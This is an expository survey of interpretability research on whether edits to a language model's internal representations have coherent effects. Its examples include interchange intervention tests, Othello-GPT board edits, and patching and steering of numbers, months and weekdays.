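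In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". A subspace partway through the network seemed to carry the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78. But in the group of inputs where swaps worked, "*A* and *B*" was almost always false, so the final answer was simply *C*. The subspace carried *C*, and the researchers had mislabelled it. A mislabelled variable can score well on this test. If *A*, *B* and *C* are each true half the time, swapping *C* alone matches the predictions for the final answer in 13 of 16 cases, or 81 percent.

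The method also works on models that the researchers did not train for the task. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name there. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24 percent of pairs. For the first three statements and the last one, 90 percent of swaps gave the predicted answer, but swaps involving the middle statements often failed.

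A high score inside a bucket can also be trivial. Li's team tested a subspace meant to carry the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. Its IIA was 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, so a high score there shows only that the swap does no damage. Swaps between cities with different languages, which someone editing the model would need, mostly failed.

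### IIA covers only the answers in the test

Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output after the swap. So even if an alignment reached 100 percent on every input, its IIA couldn't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same outputs after every tested swap but work differently inside.

This led them to drop the algorithm. In their method, the researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule for how a swap should change them. For example, one question about the colour of coconuts labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. If the source question has its correct option in fourth place, the answer should change from C to A. The training targets come from the unedited model's own probabilities, so nobody has to supply correct answers. With the same data and training budget, the method did about as well as DAS.

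Training a subspace on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones matters when the model is wrong. On school science questions, Muratore and Mathis tested swaps from source questions that Gemma-2 2B had answered incorrectly. A subspace trained on the model's probabilities transferred the model's actual answer in 85.9 percent of cases, compared with 72.1 percent for one trained on the correct answers. Correct answers describe the task, so a subspace that fits them can be a poorer match for what the model computes.

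A swap can also pass on the tested questions and fail on others that depend on the same variable, which is a larger problem for coherence. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces in Gemma-2 2B for the position of the correct option, using questions with letter labels. When the base question had letter labels, swaps worked on at least 92 percent of pairs, even if the source question had digit labels. When the base question had digit labels, swaps worked on only 45 to 49 percent of pairs, although the model answered 95 percent of such questions correctly without intervention. DAS had the same problem. The model apparently uses something besides this subspace when the options have digit labels.

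IIA measures coherence only over the consequences that the researcher includes. For the Eiffel Tower, the model could reach an IIA of 100 percent on "Which city is it in?" without also changing its answers about the country or the tallest structure in Paris. A researcher can add these answers as further outputs of the algorithm, but then somebody has to decide the right answer to each question. Researchers also dispute whether the model ordinarily uses the subspace that DAS finds, and IIA does not settle this.

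### Interactions that single patches miss

Most patching experiments change one place in the model at a time. Suppose patching one attention head raises the score of the correct answer by 0.5. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether the head would still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. An edit can behave coherently across contexts only if its effects carry over in this way, and single patches generally can't show that they do.

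Their argument works with two numbers. Let part A of a network have output *a* and feed part B, which computes *b* = 2*a*. On the ordinary run *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. If a researcher patches A to 3, B recomputes and *b* becomes 6. If the researcher patches B to 5, *a* stays at 1. Whatever values the researcher tries, single patches reach only states where *b* = 2*a* or *a* = 1. These are two straight lines, which Kadu's team calls arms. Now compare two hypotheses about the final score:

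- **Separate effects:** score = *a* + *b*
- **Interaction:** score = *a* + *b* + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2*a*)

The extra term is zero everywhere on both arms, so the hypotheses give the same result whenever the researcher patches only one part. They differ when the researcher patches both parts at once. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the separate-effects hypothesis gives 8 and the interaction hypothesis gives 6.

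To measure how much single patches can miss, the team considered every hypothesis that is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two parts, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. Along each arm, where only one part varies, it becomes a polynomial in one variable with 4 coefficients. The arms cross at the ordinary state, so they share one coefficient and together fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. Single patches miss the other 3, or 30 percent. With five parts, the arms fix only 16 of the 56 coefficients, so single patches miss 71.4 percent.

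Those figures apply to idealised, straight-line connections. With a softmax connection, no polynomial interaction of this kind is completely hidden from single patches. In 185 recorded runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches could also detect any cubic interaction, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, in states reached by patching both parts than in those reached by single patches.

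A direct test needs the score in four situations: the ordinary run, A changed with B held fixed, B changed with A held fixed, and both changed.

*T* = score(both) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither)

If B's effect is the same whatever happens to A, *T* is zero. In the example, separate effects give 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0, and the interaction gives 6 + 3 − 6 + 3 = 6. DAS can also make such joint changes by swapping several variables at once, each from its own source prompt.

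Kadu and colleagues ran the test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then says John handed over a drink, the model names Mary as the recipient. Name Mover heads copy to the output the name that appears only once, and earlier S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover's output by an average of only 2.62 percent of its typical size across the states tested. The largest deviation in a run was typically 17.4 percent. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the changes stayed within the size limits the team had set in advance, but a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, so the team treats the finding as exploratory.

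The result supports the assumption that the effects of these heads on the final score are nearly additive. But the S-Inhibition heads affect the Name Movers mainly by changing which name they copy, and the experiment leaves this out because the team set the Name Mover's output by hand in every test.

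## Does editing a represented game board change the legal moves to match?

We can list everything that an edit to a game board should change, which we can't do for most facts. If one disc on an Othello board turns from black to white, the rules determine exactly which moves become legal and which stop being legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this in *Emergent World Representations* to test Othello-GPT, a small language model that they had trained only on lists of moves. When they edited its representation of the board, its predicted moves nearly always changed to match.

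### A model that has only seen moves

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on, and these squares are the model's whole vocabulary. "C5" means row C, column 5.

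Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position. Its main training set was 20 million games in which each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, with no information about the rules or the shape of the board. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability, as *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) points out.

After training, the model's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this. A new model trained without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of the possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

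The team then trained probes to read from the model's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that computes a weighted sum was wrong on more than 20 percent of squares at every layer. A small neural network probe was wrong on only 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent when the model had random weights. The internal state therefore contained information about the board, but the model might not have used it to choose moves.

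### Flipping one disc

Suppose Black opens with C5, which flips the white disc on D5. Black now has C5, D4, D5 and E5, and White has only E4. A researcher then edits the model's state so that it represents D5 as white again.

| Board | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|
| Actual, with D5 black | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited, with D5 white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 is no longer legal because it depended on trapping the black disc on D5. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each traps a black disc against the white disc now on D5. C4 and E6 don't depend on D5, so they should stay legal. No real game can reach the edited board, since Black's first move always flips a disc.

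Li and Hopkins's team made such edits as follows:

1. Run the model on the moves so far and take the state at the last move in layer 4.
2. Adjust the state by gradient descent until the probe reads the desired board. The weights of the model and the probe stay fixed.
3. Let the next layer run, then edit its output in the same way. Repeat this up to the last layer.
4. Take the model's *N* likeliest moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Count the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

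Each adjustment in step 2 is

*x*′ = *x* − α × ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is the state, α is the step size and *L* is the probe's cross-entropy loss for the desired board.

On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the model's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. The edit reduced this to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Each illegal move in the top *N* pushes out a legal one, so every mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94 percent of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves, and 0.06 means at least 97 percent.

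The unreachable boards are the strongest part of the evidence. No training game contained them, so the model can't have learned their legal moves in training and must have computed them, at least in part, from the edited squares. The result also shows that an edit can produce coherent behaviour even when the edited board never occurs in training.

### The board in terms of "mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Earlier weighted-sum probes had looked for the disc's colour instead, and their failure had suggested that the model represented the board in a complicated, nonlinear way. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a weighted-sum probe was right on up to 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent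 for "black", "white" and "empty".

The labels matter so much because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't compute a product. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's turn is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe can therefore read "mine" easily but not "black". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared such probes with a baseline that records who played on each square but never flips a disc. It also found the strongest evidence for a represented board when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

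Knowing the direction made editing much simpler because it removed the need for gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the state at each layer. They also tested erasing a disc.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient edit | Vector edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

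The vector edit worked at least as well as the gradient edit and is easier to interpret. The gradient method could in principle find any change that satisfies a flexible probe. The vector method can use only one direction per square and label, so its success is better evidence that the model itself uses those directions.

### Why a single edit wears off

Both methods change several layers because a change to one layer often doesn't last. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and layer 6 flipped it back. They repeated the edit at later layers, and eventually the model stopped reversing it.

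The edit changes only the state at the last move. Every earlier position still holds information from the real game, and attention in the next layer can bring it back. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or that the model may repair its computation after a disturbance, as researchers have seen in other language models.

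The model also represents related information in other directions. For instance, Nanda's team found a direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Subtracting it for one of the flipped discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a substantial effect but weaker than that of editing the board directly.

The starting layer matters too. Li and Hopkins's team got their best results by starting at layer 4 and editing five layers. Starting earlier disturbs layers in which the board isn't yet represented reliably. Starting very late changes the board that the probe reads, but leaves the model too few layers to turn it into new moves. That failure makes it unlikely that the edits work by pushing the output directly towards certain moves.

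### Does this count as a world model?

Researchers often describe Othello-GPT as having a "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a testable definition of the term. It splits the network in two at an internal state, which contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can map it to a simplified description of the world. To rule out trivial cases, the same kind of function must not be able to get that description directly from the input or the output. The world model is causal if it determines some aspect of what the network does, and causally complete if it determines the whole output.

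The Othello edits fit this definition awkwardly because they change one position in many layers, whereas a clean cut through a transformer includes the states at all positions in one layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply that each layer is a separate cut with its own version of the board, and that the experiment edits several of these versions. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper, on which some layers write the board while others are already using it. So one layer may be enough to read the board, but controlling it may require edits to several. They also think a future method might succeed by editing all positions in a single layer.

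This reply is reasonable, and it means that the represented board affects the moves as a world model should. But it also implies that there is no single place where a researcher can change the board once and rely on the rest of the network to follow.

### How much does the model rely on the board?

The model seems to use both its represented board and simpler rules to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in earlier layers than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked at that stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

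Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the model gets from the board to the moves. Short rules about the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 5 fairly well. One such rule might be that a square is empty, the next square on a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8 percent of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe, but the model usually had other ways to find the move.

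Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tuned models on small datasets that gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that generalises by board should give those sequences the same label. The Othello models instead tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves, treating different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

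This limits what the editing results imply but doesn't contradict them, since they concern the task the model was trained on. After a board edit, the model might predict moves that are legal on the edited board but fail to update its answer to a new question, such as which player has more discs, even though the edited board determines that answer.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time after training on the full set of random games. The models' internal representations were also similar enough to map onto one another. This suggests the original result isn't peculiar to one small network, but the comparison doesn't involve editing a represented board. When the models had to produce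 two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

### A map that exists only in the prompt

An experiment in *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary language models. The researchers placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a 3×3 grid and took a random walk between neighbouring squares. The prompt contained only the list of words visited. After enough words, Google's Gemma-2-2B predicted words that neighbour the current one, and its internal states formed a recognisable grid. The model can't have learned this map in training, because the researchers made it up.

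They then tried to move the model to another square by replacing its representation of the last word with that of a target word. If the edit worked, the model would predict the target's neighbours. When they did this with features from standard sparse autoencoders, the predictions hardly changed.

Lubana and colleagues argue that these autoencoders suit this task poorly because they treat each token's features as independent of those before it, while a position on this map is defined only by the earlier words. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. Editing the predictable part had the intended effect on the model for four of the nine squares. Editing the new part also worked for two of those four.

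A failed edit may therefore reflect a poor choice of what to edit, as with black and white in Othello. But the better method still failed on five squares, and the experiment doesn't show why. One possible reason, suggested by the Othello results, is that the edit changed only the last word, while hundreds of earlier words still carried information about the real walk.

### From Othello to general language models

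Othello is a favourable case for editing because the model's only task was to predict legal moves, which depend almost entirely on the board, and the training games showed the consequences of each disc millions of times. Training pushes a general language model much less strongly to keep its answer about where the Eiffel Tower is consistent with its answer about the tallest structure in Paris, and the model may hold other copies of the old fact that an edit doesn't change.

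The model works out the board from the moves in the prompt rather than recalling it as a stored fact, so the closest equivalent in ordinary text is something like who is holding the keys at this point in a story. The Othello results therefore provide little evidence about editing facts in the weights. They also cover only the next move. If the game continued, the list of earlier moves would still imply the original board, and the 1,000-case tests don't measure whether the edit's effect would last.

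The practical lessons are more likely to carry over. Researchers need to find the variable in the form the model uses, change it after the model has computed it but before later layers have finished using it, and check whether other positions restore the old value. There is also some evidence that a model can represent a board under more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello* (2026), models trained on a mixture of Othello variants still represented "mine", "yours" and "empty" linearly, although the probes were less accurate than in models trained on a single game.

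Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers can at best hope to find local world models in general-purpose models. A local world model explains behaviour only in some contexts, so editing one could have fully coherent effects in one kind of task and no effect in another.

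## Does changing a represented number change the arithmetic that follows?

In arithmetic, as in Othello, anyone can work out exactly what an edit should change. If a model is adding 6 and 8 and a researcher changes the represented 8 to a 9, the answer should become 15. Most of the models in these experiments learned from ordinary text and use numbers for sums, dates and times of day, so researchers can also check whether an edit that works in one task works in another.

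### One direction for size

The simplest way for a model to represent numbers would be along a single direction, with larger numbers further along it. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for such a direction in two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. They gave the models addition problems using numbers with two to ten digits and trained linear probes to read the logarithm of each number from the models' internal states. The probes' estimates correlated closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half of the estimates were within 1 percent of the correct number.

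The team then pushed Mistral-7B's state along the probe's direction while it answered four-digit sums. The best result came from editing layers 14 to 19, when the model gave a larger answer than before 73 percent of the time. They counted any larger answer as a success, which is a weak criterion because if the original answer was 6912, both 6913 and 9999 would count. The result shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, but not that the model calculated correctly with a changed number.

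In a patching experiment from the same study, the researchers ran the model on 5678 + 1234 and replaced the layer-8 state at one digit of the first number with the state from a run in which that number was 9999.

| Digit replaced by 9 | Model's answer | Sum that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
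| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

Every answer is correct for the changed number. Replacing the 6 creates a new carry into the thousands column, which the answer includes. But this is a single example, and the edit changes an input before the model has added anything. Editing a number that the model has computed requires a better account of how models represent numbers.

### A line and several circles

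Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that a number has a position on a line and also a position on each of several circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and approximated the state for a number *a* as

state(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

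The brackets contain nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine (Fourier features) for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the matrix *C* by regression to turn these values into a pattern over the whole state. They call the shape a generalised helix, because a helix is a circle stretched along a line.

On a circle with period *T*, a number goes once round every *T* steps, so its angle is 360° × *a*/*T*. The number 14 has the value 14 on the line and these positions on the circles:

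| Period | Remainder of 14 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 14 | 50.4° | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could confuse them, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The circle with period 100 is still needed to tell 14 from 24 or 64.

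Addition is simple in this code because angles add. On the circle with period 10, the number 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum is 504°, a full turn plus 144°, which is the angle for 14. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the codes for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a code for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. The code for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

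To test whether GPT-J uses this code, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the model's state at that number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, inserting the model's real state for the right number raised the score by 8.34. Inserting the nine-value approximation, made of a line and circles, raised it by 7.21, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the approximation raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real state. A general-purpose compression of the state to the same size raised it by 6.65, so the model must use something for multiplication that the line and circles leave out. Editing only the line and circles could therefore produce a correct sum without producing a correct product.

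A model may also be unable to use the circles in its states. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong periodic patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. A linear probe could usually read a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings but did no better than chance on the LSTM's, although the LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10. A strong pattern at period 10 means that the average embeddings for different last digits are far apart, but the LSTM's embeddings of individual numbers were so scattered around those averages that the groups overlapped.

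### From 6 + 8 to February

Months and weekdays also have circular representations, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer "What month is six months after August?", rather than moving six steps around a ring of twelve. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, the second month of the next year.

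The model's errors also suggest that it does not do this arithmetic by moving around a ring. On questions that add as many as 24 months to a starting month, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of the time when the sum was higher. If it moved around a ring, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January".

The team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, if they swap the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should become December. They did the same for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain addition, training a separate subspace for each task and variable. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent at layer 18.

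| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Right after the MLP, the score for the starting month drops by about 80 points, because the model has begun to combine the two inputs. The pattern is similar in all four tasks, which suggests a shared mechanism. It doesn't show what the model has computed at that point, because a ring and a sum would both allow these swaps.

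Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between tasks. They ran the model on "6+8=" and copied part of its layer-18 state into the run on a month question. They copied only the subspace spanned by the learned answer directions of both tasks. If the model represents the answer as a plain sum at this stage, the later layers should treat the imported 14 like any other month sum, and the model should answer "February", which it usually did.

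In the reverse patch, which copied the same subspace from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, a number that appears in neither the month question nor its answer. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model gave different numbers for them after the patch. The patch never raised the probability of a month name, so it wasn't carrying over a finished answer.

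Patching can also show where a wrong answer comes from. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its state into an addition prompt gives the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions the model got wrong, 63 percent of such patches gave the correct sum. Many of its mistakes therefore happen when it converts the sum to a month, so correcting the represented sum wouldn't fix them.

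### Twenty-eight neurons for four tasks

The team then looked for the neurons that compute the sum. They selected the 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP whose outputs lay most within the answer subspace for plain addition, about 0.2 percent of that MLP's neurons. They switched off these 28 neurons in one test and all the others in the MLP in another. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, with calendar questions limited to one full cycle.

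| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Plain addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |

The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side, as expected if the circle with period 2 helps separate neighbouring numbers.

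The shared mechanism helps coherence because researchers can change one kind of representation and predict the effect in all four tasks, without needing separate edits for months, hours and plain sums. But the study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "What month is four months before July?" The researchers also didn't work out how the model turns a sum into a month.

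### How firmly the sum controls the answer

Patching does not reliably control the sum. When Feucht and colleagues patched a month question into an addition prompt, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. These numbers are easy to confuse because they differ by 100, so they have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, including all those in the table for 14. The team suggests that the model never needs to represent hundreds in calendar questions, so the patch doesn't specify them. They reported that the patch revealed the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting these "+100" answers as correct.

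Patching from plain addition into calendar questions gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in each task. On month questions, the patched model did about as well as the unedited model on comparable sums, so most of the failures there may come from the conversion step. The paper doesn't report this comparison for weekdays or hours.

Weekdays also needed an adjustment. With Monday as 1, the sums from the reverse patch were too high by 4, so the researchers treated Monday as 5 when they patched in the other direction. In a later steering experiment, they got the best results by treating Saturday as 0, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering after seeing some of the results, the weekday evidence is weaker than the evidence for months.

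In the steering experiment, the team set the represented sum directly instead of copying it from another prompt. They trained probes on plain addition to find each circle, then used them to move the state to the angle for a target sum *n*′:

new position = α × *r* × (cos(2π*n*′/*T*), sin(2π*n*′/*T*))

Here *r* is the state's original distance from the centre of the circle with period *T*, and α scales that distance. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7. Setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

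On average across many prompts, this steering moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks. That is good evidence that the model uses the circles, because the probes were not trained on calendar questions. But the researchers used α = 10, which puts the state ten times further from the centre than it was, so the steering might succeed partly by overwhelming other information in the state. Results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January". The researchers conclude that these features may not fully override the computation in later layers.

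### Following the curve instead of cutting across it

Manifold steering tries to change a represented value while keeping the model's state close to those it ordinarily produces. Wurgaft and colleagues do this with the curve they fitted through the average layer-28 state for each answer. Before averaging, they reduced the states to the 64 directions of greatest variation. The curve is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials joined smoothly, and for days and months it closes into a loop. Each point has a coordinate *u* that gives its position along the curve. To steer from one day to another, the researchers steadily increase or decrease *u* and replace the model's state with the corresponding point on the curve.

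The difference between the two kinds of path is where the averaging happens. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the states for the two days, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are their coordinates, and *t* runs from 0 to 1, then

straight path: (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t**h*₁

curved path: *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *t**u*₁)

The function *s* turns a coordinate back into a state. Averaging states cuts across the ring, while averaging coordinates stays on it.

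A perfect circle of radius 1 shows why probability jumps along the straight path. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days to that midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away, and the furthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away. Because the state isn't close to any day, small differences in how later layers respond can determine which day gets the probability. Halfway along the curve, Tuesday and Wednesday are each 0.45 away and clearly closer than the other days, so probability can pass through them on its way to Thursday.

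The researchers also compared distances inside the model with distances between its outputs. They treated the model's probabilities for the possible answers as a point in a second space and fitted a curve through these points. For each pair of answers, they measured the distance along this output curve and compared it with two distances between the internal states, one along the internal curve and one in a straight line. The table gives the correlations.

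| Task | Distance along the internal curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for the internal curve are less surprising than they look, because both curves pass through the same answers in the same order, so answers many steps apart will be far apart on both. An optimisation experiment provides stronger evidence. The team started with a smooth path through the model's outputs and searched for internal states that would produce it. The search did not require these states to follow the internal curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was much looser, with an *R*² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

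Manifold steering can also change one property while preserving another. In a 5×5 version of the word-grid task from the last section, moving the state along one dimension of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that dimension with little effect on the other. This gave better control than a straight path, but the researchers had to know the grid in advance. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that existing versions of manifold steering need labelled averages and a known cyclic or sequential structure. They propose a way to learn the paths without these.

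It is unclear how much of this is arithmetic. Feucht's team found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a ring for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the model has computed the sum. Wurgaft's edits at layer 28 therefore change an answer the model has mostly worked out, whereas the patches at layer 18 change a number the model still has to convert.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether states between two days represent times between them. If a state halfway between Wednesday and Thursday meant late on Wednesday, moving the model to that state should change the time it predicts after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The move changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change in a direction that does represent time of day changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes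 on Tuesday", mostly moved the state towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. A smooth change in the probabilities of the seven days therefore doesn't mean that the states in between represent meaningful times.

### A quotient that the answer doesn't use

In the month questions, patching showed that the model uses the sum. A number that a probe can read just as easily may play no such role, as Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found in small transformers that they trained from scratch. The task was to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The position *D* counts digits from the right, starting at 0:

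digit = ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the quotient is 255/16, or about 15.9. Rounding down gives 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, which is the answer. A model might follow this formula by computing *B*^*D*, then the quotient, then the answer.

The models answered 99.83 percent of new combinations of number and base correctly, and they seemed to contain the intermediate values. At the token for *D*, linear probes predicted *B*^*D* almost perfectly (*R*² = 1.00) and the quotient nearly as well (0.96), while a regression on *N*, *B* and *D* reached only 0.50 for the quotient. But the probes also did well on models with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as on the trained ones, because an untrained network already mixes its inputs in ways that make many such values readable.

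To test whether the answer depended on the quotient, Darade and Thorat changed only the information the answer positions receive through attention from the token for *D*. At every layer, they replaced it with its value from a run on another prompt. If the other prompt has *N* = 100, the quotient stored at the token is 100/16 = 6.25, so the model should now answer 6 instead of 15 if the answer depended on the quotient.

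| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions used this token only for information about which digit to output. In a further search, the model still reached 93.4 percent accuracy with about 20 percent of its attention connections. In the remaining circuits, information about *N*, *B* and *D* mostly reached the answer positions separately.

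If researchers had found the quotient with a probe and edited it at that token, the edit would probably have had no effect through this route. They might then have concluded that the model's arithmetic was incoherent, when they had edited a value that the answer didn't depend on. Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that the answer positions may still compute something like the quotient.

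### How far arithmetic meets the tests of coherence

Editing a represented number works well in arithmetic when the test is only whether the model gives the intended answer. It works less well when the question takes a different form, and worst when the edit has to change one part of a calculation and leave the rest alone.

An answer with several digits is a useful test because one change to a represented number may have to affect several tokens. Google's Gemma4-12B, a 48-layer model, writes numbers one digit at a time. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to find a subspace of 22 directions at layer 43 of this model. After a swap, the model wrote the complete target number in 69 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the task. The directions most closely aligned with the circles reproduced only 23 percent of this effect, compared with 84 percent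 in Llama-3.1-8B. An edit based on circles alone would therefore work much less well in Gemma than in Llama.

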